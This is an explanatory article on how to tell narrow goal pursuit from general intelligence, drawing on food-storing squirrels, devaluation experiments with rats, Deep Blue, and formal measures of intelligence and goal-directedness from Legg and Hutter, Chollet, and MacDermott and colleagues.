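# Narrow goal pursuit and general intelligence in animals and artificial agents

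## What separates doing one thing well from general intelligence?

Many animals and machines pursue a single goal persistently and well, such as the birds and rodents that store food for the winter and the programs that beat any human at a particular game. Researchers in animal behaviour, artificial intelligence and philosophy disagree about how much this success reveals about the system that achieves it, partly because they use the word "intelligence" differently. Some mean the ability to find effective means to any given goal (instrumental intelligence). Others mean the ability to reach many different goals in many settings, including unfamiliar ones (general intelligence). A system that reliably brings about one kind of result in one kind of setting is a narrow optimiser, and it can be superb at its task without having general intelligence.

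The fox squirrel, a North American tree squirrel, caches nuts by burying each one in a separate spot to eat later. Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, gave wild squirrels in Berkeley, California, fifteen nuts one at a time and filmed them. A squirrel turns the nut in its mouth, sometimes flicks its head while holding it (probably to judge weight or spoilage), carries it off, digs, tamps the nut down with its front teeth and covers it with leaves and loose soil. Many of these movements are innate, but squirrels sensibly adjust their effort to the season and the type of nut. They spent about 42 seconds on each cache in summer, when food was scarce, and 21 in autumn, and they carried hazelnuts for about twice as long as the more perishable peanuts. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*,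 found that squirrels fetching four kinds of nut from one place tended to bury each kind in its own area.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched a tree of possible moves and replies and chose the line that came out best against strong defence. Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the project taught researchers little about human thought, and that neither their knowledge nor their machine carried over to anything but similar board games. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

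Deep Blue could only play chess, but an animal with a narrow routine, such as a squirrel that buries nuts, can also do other things. In *Inhibitory control and memory in the search process for a modified problem*, grey squirrels faced a puzzle on which their preferred solution no longer worked. All of them solved the changed puzzle on the first trial, though the sample was small. Nobody has shown that either squirrels or Deep Blue can consider whether their goals, storing nuts or winning at chess, are worth pursuing.

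People judging whether such systems are intelligent tend to conflate three properties. The first is range, or how many goals and settings the agent can handle. The second is having a world model, which is information inside the agent that could be used to predict what each action would lead to. The third is goal reflection, in which the agent assesses and possibly revises its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake.

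An agent can have a world model without being able to handle a wide range of environments, and vice versa. Deep Blue had a kind of world model, because tree search needs rules that give the next position after any move, but it could do almost nothing except play chess. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action in each situation. It picks the action with the highest average nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, but it has no world model, because its table doesn't record which situation follows which.

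An agent can have the greatest possible range and the best possible world model without reflecting on its goals. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the greatest expected reward, but it never reconsiders its goal of getting more reward. It is harder to imagine an agent that reconsiders its goals without a world model, since judging a goal seems to require some idea of what pursuing it would bring about. But an agent could reconsider its goals without having much range. A person who could only play chess, for example, might still decide to stop. Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for the others, and the sections below examine each separately. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon base an objection to the case for existential risk from AI on the difference between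 intelligence with and without goal reflection.

### Agents, rewards and world models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the current standard vocabulary for work on artificial agents. An agent acts in an environment. The state is the full situation of the environment at a given moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. An action is what the agent does next. A policy is the rule that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at the task. Reinforcement learning changes the policy through trial and error so that the agent collects more reward.

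Legg and Hutter illustrate most of this with a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the rounds. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. This bias is part of the state, but the player cannot see it. Guessing two now wins 64% of rounds, guessing one wins 32%, and guessing none wins 4%.

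Two players could both settle on "always guess two", one by trying each guess many times and noticing which wins most often, the other by counting heads and estimating the bias. Their policies and winnings would then be identical. But if the game changes so that players must guess whether the two coins will match, the second player can use the estimated bias, which is a small world model, to work out immediately that they match 68% of the time. The first player has only a tally of wins and must start again.

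Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for different things, from video generators to learned simulators, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. A narrower definition, which counts only information that bears on the results of the agent's own actions, is more useful for judging what an agent's success shows. The agent may have learned this information, or its programmers may have supplied it, as Deep Blue's did. Zhu says an agent can learn a policy without an explicit world model, but acting well often requires it to capture relevant parts of the environment implicitly. Several theorems, discussed later, concern when this is necessary.

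### A score averaged over all environments

By Chollet's account, Legg and Hutter condensed no fewer than 70 definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a number. For an agent with policy π,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, while the results of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have a huge K.

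The environments can't all get equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight so that the score favours agents that apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58.

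Take a toy case with only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in A and 0 elsewhere gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 throughout gets 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525, and comes out slightly ahead. The lead is fragile, as other description lengths show:

| Description lengths of A, B, C (bits) | Weights | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.6 throughout) |
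|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.525 |

Making B's description one bit longer puts the specialist ahead. This specialist beats this generalist whenever A carries more than 60% of the total weight. Deep Blue is closer to the bottom row, because the rules of chess take far more bits to describe than the simplest environments do. Its one excellent score therefore carries almost no weight, and Legg and Hutter rank it below the learner that keeps a table of average rewards.

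The description length K depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter answer this concern by noting that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it matters much more here because K is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The simplest environments also carry nearly all the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those at 100 or below almost completely determine an agent's score. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on the machine might be useful. With a machine on which chess is easy to program, the formula would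 measure chess intelligence.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. With enough weight on this environment, the policy's score can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other weights can put AIXI near the minimum. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the agent's first action leads to either full reward forever or none, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and AIXI is in the lower group if its first action is the wrong one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

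These machines are contrived, so the problem may not arise with a sensible choice. Legg and Joel Veness tested a simple reference machine in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using randomly sampled programs as test environments. The results largely matched the theory's predictions, and small changes to the machine did not alter them qualitatively. This is mildly encouraging because it was the first machine they tried, but they tried only one. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on another machine still leaves that other machine to be chosen.

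Anyone who calls one system more general than another has to supply a list of settings and judge how much each one counts. The formula makes this requirement clear, but it does not provide a neutral ranking of squirrels, chess programs and people. Researchers still find it useful in this looser way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses it as the basis for some deliberately coarse categories of machine capability.

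The formula also does not restrict how an agent works internally. Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it stores AIXI's actions for enough early steps, whatever it does afterwards. Such a table contains no explicit predictions. The score does not show whether someone could recover predictions from the pattern of its choices.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

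Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it by supplying either priors or training data. Priors are knowledge that the system has before it meets the task, and Deep Blue's programmers relied on them. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet describes a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles every new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any such game, but it would be no better at anything else.

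Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skill over some scope of tasks, adjusted for how much those tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. If two systems have similar priors and similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. His formal version separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it outputs for one game is a skill program. By this standard, the intelligence that produced Deep Blue's chess skill was mostly that of its engineers.

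This explains why skill at a task is much stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which could have been applied to many other skills. A program can come to play well without using such an ability. Chollet's other example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

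Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility encounters nothing new, so it does not generalise. An image classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in an unknown kitchen would generalise broadly. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The strictest test, he adds, uses situations that are new to the system's developer as well as to the system. The closest equivalent of a developer for a squirrel is evolution, so its innate digging and tamping count as priors, however well they work. Its performance on the changed puzzle is therefore better evidence of intelligence than its success at storing nuts.

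Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. Human intelligence is general only over the tasks that humans meet, and it is poor elsewhere. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. On this view, any claim of general intelligence must state its scope, and for now Chollet would use the human one. This way of weighting tasks is more open than hiding the weights in a reference machine, though it is still a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, makes a similar complaint about Chollet's own benchmark, a set of abstract visual puzzles. It warns that the benchmark may measure little more than aptitude for that class of puzzle.

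The two approaches overlap, since a learner that picks up new skills quickly will tend to do well across many environments. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) combines them, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition explicitly excludes narrow specialists. The two approaches differ in how much weight they give to the way a system acquired its abilities, so a system with a vast store of ready-made skills could score high on Legg and Hutter's measure but close to zero on Chollet's.

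Neither Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence nor Chollet's measures whether an agent reflects on its goals, so an agent could reach the top of either scale without doing so. Legg and Hutter fix the agent's goal as reward. They argue that this is not very restrictive, because the environment determines what earns reward, much as a trainer can get a dog to perform many different tricks for the same treat. Chollet assumes that the system aims to produce skilful programs and does not model why it should. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes his definition as not depending on whether a system sets its own goals.

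## How can a routine, a habit and a plan be told apart?

A squirrel that buries a nut could be following a routine, a largely fixed set of responses that the nut triggers. It could be acting from habit, repeating what has paid off before without predicting what will happen this time. (Habit seems the least likely explanation, since the squirrel may not eat the nut until months later.) Or it could be planning, burying the nut because it predicts that the nut will still be there in winter and wants that result. An observer would see much the same behaviour in each case. The measures of intelligence described above don't distinguish the three either, because they depend on how well an agent does or how quickly it learns. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, starting with what makes behaviour goal-directed.

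### Persistence and plasticity

In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour by its outward pattern. Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that its mark was plasticity, or movement towards a goal under varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel later added persistence, or getting back on course after a disturbance. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo shows plasticity because it can find its target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it shows persistence by turning back towards the ship once they have gone. A bacterium swimming towards sugar and a student who stops to greet a friend on the way to a lecture also have both properties.

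Lee and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as matters of degree and propose ways to measure them. Persistence is how much more often the system moves towards the goal than it would by chance. Plasticity depends on how much longer the system's path becomes when it starts further from the goal, compared with the path of something that heads straight there. They tried these measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and the two properties seemed partly independent.

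But both also occur in things that nobody would say have goals. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel excluded the ball because it has no parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation. In the torpedo, a shift in the angle of the incoming sound makes several parts act together to turn the rudder. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what is inside the system, so an observer who sees only movements cannot apply it.

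An organism's movements also leave its goal unclear. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day, mainly in response to light. Their goal might be to keep the light around them constant, but the behaviour probably evolved for a benefit linked to light, such as avoiding predators. If a salmon's home stream has dried up, where the salmon ends up does not show where it was trying to go. People often pursue a goal only briefly before giving up, so a lack of persistence does not show that there was no goal.

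Persistence and plasticity are therefore reasonable evidence that a system's behavior is directed toward a goal, but weak evidence about the mechanism that directs it. The bacterium shows both, and a few chemical reactions are enough to explain its behavior.

### The intentional stance and the thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought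 to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

This works well for a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its program can predict that it won't take a knight if it would eventually lose a rook as a result. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity with this strategy is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He applies the strategy to mammals, insects and even clams, and to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" the room is warm enough.

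Many philosophers took the thermostat as a sign that Dennett's account had gone wrong. A defender of the stance can reply that a thermostat's beliefs would be extremely thin. They could not be about boilers or rooms, because the same device would work unchanged if someone connected it to a refrigerator. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Dennett should have excluded thermostats. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

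Bennett imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. Another animal might respond to many different sights and smells and get food in many ways, with no stimulus or movement common to all of them. The only description that covers all these episodes is that each time the animal could do something to get food, and did it. That description also supports predictions that no single rule would give, such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett refines the description to allow for mistakes, since a real animal will sometimes snap at something that only resembles food. The thermostat fails the condition because one rule linking temperature to a switch covers everything it does.

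The unity condition is a clear improvement on Dennett's account, and it helps explain why the thermostat example irritated people. Bennett accepts that it makes this a matter of degree. Squirrels that spend longer on each cache when food is scarce meet the condition more fully than the tentacled animal does, though a handful of rules might still explain their behavior. But the condition doesn't separate plans from habits. An animal could acquire many habits, each because the behavior had once led to food, and "gets food" would then be the only thing those habits had in common.

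### Changing what an action does

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to make these ideas exact. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have adapted if the pipe had been wider.

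Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

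If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, choosing left gives the mouse its 0.70 chance of getting it. Left is also the better choice if the experimenter leaves the cheese mostly on the right but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. If the experimenter makes both changes together, right is best again. A mouse that changed its choice to match each of these changes would show that its choices depend on their outcomes.

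The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change from earlier rounds, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the squares repeatedly. A change made in only one round, after the mouse has settled on its policy, is not a useful test because the mouse could not have known about it. Given suitable experiments, their algorithm identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

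By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the device on in cold rooms even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but a trained policy generally won't adapt once it is frozen. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The same is presumably true of the innate parts of a squirrel's digging, which evolution shaped to fit the consequences of digging. A frozen network whose actions depend on a long record of what it has seen is a harder case, because it could still adjust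 to a change within an episode.

This criterion distinguishes routines from habits and plans fairly well. An individual with a fixed routine doesn't adapt when its actions stop working, while one acting from habit adapts after enough bad results, and a planner adapts too. The definition doesn't specify how the adaptation comes about, so it doesn't distinguish habits from plans.

It also has a technical weakness. The algorithm requires someone to label certain variables in advance as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how the other variables depend on one another. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, later pointed out with other colleagues that a modeller can describe essentially the same situation with or without these labels. The algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions.

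### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a numerical measure on Dennett's idea that goals are whatever helps to predict behaviour. They call it maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Entropy here measures how random an agent's choices are.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that an agent could achieve, one finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. These policies model an agent that pursues the goal with more or less skill, and making them as random as possible avoids further assumptions. One then selects the policy that best predicts what the agent actually does. The score is how much better this policy predicts the agent's behavior than the assumption that the agent chooses at random.

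MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese with probability p. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β stands for how rational the agent is. With β = ln 2, the two actions get weights of 2 and 1/2, or four to one, which is a probability of 80% for the better action. So for a mouse that picks the better action 80% of the time, this model predicts its choices as well as any model could. The score then reduces to

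score = ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here ln 2, about 0.69, is the entropy of a fair coin toss, and H(p) is the entropy of the mouse's choice. The units are nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. For p = 0.8, H is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50, so the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.

| Chance of choosing the better action | Entropy of the choice (nats) | Score (nats) |
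|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark such cases. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for the goal of getting cheese because it succeeds only half the time, but it would get the maximum score if the cheese were always on the left.

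The score also depends on how hard the task is. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it towards the drop. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy and widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to between 16 and 22. This makes sense, because doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies would do well. When they searched instead for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those counted.

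The score depends only on which actions the agent takes and how often, so even the highest possible score does not show that the agent predicts anything. Suppose one mouse turns towards the stronger smell by reflex, another has learned to do so by trial and error, and a third pictures both squares before it moves. If all three are flawless, they all score 0.69, which is the maximum.

### The devalued lever

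Psychologists who study animals can tell habits from plans, at least in favourable cases, with a test based on two criteria for goal-directed action, which Anthony Dickinson proposed and Okasha sets out. The action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants its outcome. It must also be sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome, so that the animal can learn, for example, that food which used to follow one action now follows another.

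Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and got another kind free. In the next step, called outcome devaluation, the experimenters made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. They did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats ate the food in question. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but doing so produced nothing.

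The rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had eaten the same two foods and both had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box could not explain the difference. The rats had never received food they disliked after pressing the lever, so they could not have learned from experience to press less. They apparently combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

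Experimenters have to leave the food out of the final test, because if pressing delivered the spoiled pellets, even a rat acting purely from habit would learn to stop. They also have to confirm that the aversion has taken hold, since a rat that keeps pressing might still like the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a more recent experiment with two levers, the researchers gave some rats lithium chloride and others harmless salt, and checked that the first group came to eat significantly fewer pellets.

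When Adams trained rats for much longer, they kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports a similar pattern after extended training. Devaluation made no significant difference to lever pressing in the unrewarded test in any of three groups of rats. The p-values ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, so none was close to significance, though this doesn't prove that devaluation had no effect.

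"Overtraining" may be the wrong name for what makes an animal insensitive to devaluation. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* cites evidence that sensitivity to devaluation depends on how much of the reward an animal has received, not on how many times it has responded. The experimenters therefore limited each mouse to 30 rewards a session during part of the training.

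Some rats show both patterns at once. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had earlier received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. In the unrewarded test, devaluing the food did not reduce their lever pressing, but it did reduce their visits to the tray where the food used to arrive, which shows that the aversion had worked. When presses began to deliver the devalued food again, the rats that were given saline instead of a further drug pressed less. It therefore seems more accurate to classify individual actions, rather than whole animals, as habitual or goal-directed.

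Some philosophers think Dickinson's criteria demand too much. Okasha agrees with those who object to the causal criterion, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions causes which reward. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible, though he admits that this standard is vaguer. The lever test, by contrast, gives a definite answer about a particular action. Researchers have since adapted it for jays that store food, as the section on food-storing animals describes.

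### A habit learner and a planner, step by step

A small calculation shows why the test works. An animal can dig in a left-hand patch, which always yields worms, or a right-hand patch, which always yields nuts. At first, worms are worth 10 to it and nuts 6. Then it eats some bad worms elsewhere, and worms are now worth only 1.

The habit learner stores one number for each patch, which reflects how rewarding digging there has been. After long experience these are 10 for the left and 6 for the right, and it digs wherever the number is higher. After each dig it updates the number for that patch:

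new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The learning rate, 0.1, is the share of the gap between expectation and result that each trial closes. The forager's bad meal doesn't change the value of either patch, because it ate those worms elsewhere. It therefore keeps digging on the left, and after n disappointing trials the value of the left patch is 1 + 9 × 0.9^n.

The planner stores what each patch yields and, separately, how much it currently wants each food. Before it digs, it predicts that the left patch will give worms, worth 1, and the right patch will give nuts, worth 6.

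| Disappointing trials so far | Habit learner's value for the left patch | Habit learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | left | right |
| 1 | 9.10 | left | right |
| 2 | 8.29 | left | right |
| 3 | 7.56 | left | right |
| 4 | 6.90 | left | right |
| 5 | 6.31 | left | right |
| 6 | 5.78 | right | right |

(The planner never digs on the left after the change, so it has no disappointing trials. Its column simply shows that it would choose the right patch every time.)

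The habit learner needs six bad trials before it switches, while the planner can switch without any. That number depends on the learning rate: at 0.5, the value of the left patch would fall to 5.5 after a single trial, while at 0.01 the switch would take 59 trials. But at any learning rate the habit learner needs at least one bad trial, so the most informative choice is the one an animal makes before it encounters the devalued food again where it used to earn it.

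The same arithmetic shows why experimenters need a control group. In an unrewarded test, the habit learner digs on the left and finds nothing, so the value it assigns to digging there falls by a tenth each time. After five trials the value is 5.9, and the learner tries the right-hand patch. It would switch on the same trial even if the worms had not been devalued. Evidence of sensitivity to devaluation therefore requires a difference between animals whose food was devalued and animals whose food was not.

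Choosing by stored values is called model-free control, and choosing by predicted outcomes is called model-based control. The planner's list of what each patch yields is a tiny world model. Deep Blue was also a planner in this sense.

Acting from habit is quick because the animal only has to compare two stored numbers, whereas predicting outcomes takes a lot of computation when each action opens up many further possibilities. After long practice in a stable setting, an animal that did predict outcomes would nearly always choose what it already does by habit. This is one plausible reason why overtrained rats stop responding to devaluation, although the experiments above don't establish it.

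### Morgan's canon

Several of these arguments rely on Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan formulated in the 1890s. Under this rule, nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it. Dennett has a similar rule against inflating explanations, and Bennett regards it as an application of something like his own unity condition.

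Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, are an example of what the rule protects against. They take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Okasha, drawing on work by Louise Barrett, reports that a simple procedure explains these detours. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and following these lines happens to take it to the prey. The spiders also seem to scan the ground before setting off, so their behaviour looks very much like planning a route. Anyone who assumed they were planning would have been wrong about how they work, and might never have looked for the lines.

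The canon is less convincing as a claim about which explanation is probably true, because a mechanism that is simpler to describe isn't always the one an animal is more likely to have. Okasha argues that if inner representations cause much of human behaviour, there is every reason to think the same may be true of some other animals, since they share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems. On this view, it would be more surprising if a closely related species produced human-like behaviour through a separate, simpler mechanism.

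Which explanation is simpler also depends on what we count. An animal that gets food in twenty ways might have twenty separate rules, each simpler than a plan. But together, the twenty rules are not obviously simpler than one ability to predict what leads to food, and they would not let us predict what the animal will do in a new situation. If it copes well there, the single ability becomes the better explanation.

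The canon seems most useful as a guide to designing experiments. A sceptic could have argued that the rats pressed less because nausea had put them off the whole box, which requires no knowledge of what the lever does. Adams and Dickinson included free food in their design to test that explanation, and the result counted against it. Once rats have passed such a test with one action, we need much less evidence to suspect planning in another of their actions than we would need to suspect it in a thermostat.

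### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a clear pass in a devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal predicts outcomes. Suppose the habit learner keeps separate values for digging when it is sick of worms and when it isn't. If it has already dug in both patches while sick of worms, it will have a low value for the left one in that condition, and will switch to nuts at once, as a planner would. A new kind of devaluation makes this explanation less plausible, because the animal has had no chance to learn values for that condition. In principle, though, a large enough lookup table, like the one Leike and Hutter describe, can imitate any finite set of a planner's choices.

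A failure shows even less about what an animal can do. Less trained rats pass the test and overtrained rats fail it with the same lever, so a failure shows only what was controlling that action at that time. An animal might also fail because it didn't notice that the food had changed, or because pressing takes so little effort that it had no reason to stop.

Behaviour in one setting may also fit several goals equally well. If cheese is the only thing around a mouse that smells of cheese, the mouse's choices won't show whether it is after the food or the smell. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score has this limitation, since it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in situations the agent has actually been in. They suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them. The score also depends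 on what is measured. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing the actions it performs, so they consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, identifying conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. That conclusion seems too broad. A finding that a rat presses less for a devalued food than a control rat does is as objective as most findings in psychology, even if it remains open whether to call the rat's inner state a goal. Okasha makes the more limited point that no behavioural experiment could detect a difference, if there is one, between an animal that really has beliefs and desires and one that behaves in every respect as if it did.

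These methods don't test for goal reflection, either. The planner in the example takes the new value of worms as given, just as it did the old one.

Looking inside the system can sometimes help. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is directed at, in a way that holds up when its surroundings change, though they consider these methods immature. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some trained networks (see the section on trained agents). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* warns that someone still has to decide which internal states count as goals.

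## How can an animal pursue a goal without understanding it?

An animal can reliably bring about a useful result without predicting or wanting it, because natural selection preserves behaviour that works, whether or not the animal understands why. Students of behaviour were slow to accept this, and *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1978), attributes the delay to a dispute between two schools of psychology. One school, led by William McDougall, held that animals pursue a purpose in everything they do, and that an unerring instinct with no natural explanation sets this purpose. McDougall attributed insects' movement towards light to instinct when it was useful, and accepted a mechanical explanation only when they flew into a flame. The other school, the behaviourists, rejected this as unscientific but ended up claiming that animals learn everything they do.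 Lorenz and his fellow ethologists, who studied behaviour as a branch of biology, looked for unlearned movements that have ordinary physical causes.

### How one movement leads to the next

Ethologists use the term "fixed action pattern" for a largely unlearned sequence of movements that a particular cue triggers. The animal often completes the sequence even when it is useless. These patterns are not completely fixed, since the movements vary in intensity and learning can add to them.

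Longer stretches of behaviour arise when the result of one step is the cue for the next. *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* (Verplanck, 1955) gives the example of the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. A male that has built a nest zigzags towards a female full of eggs, gets closer with each pass and then swims straight to the nest entrance. If she doesn't follow, he turns back and repeats the dance until she does. The male needs no idea of the young fish that will result, because the female's movements trigger his next step.

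A digger wasp's work at her nest has a similar structure. She paralyses a cricket or caterpillar with her sting and stores it in a burrow as food for her larva. Four rules roughly describe how she gets it in:

1. If she is holding prey away from the burrow, she carries it to the entrance.
2. If she has brought prey to the entrance, she puts it down and goes inside.
3. If she has just come out and the prey is within reach, she drags it in.
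4. If she has just come out and the prey is out of reach, she fetches it.

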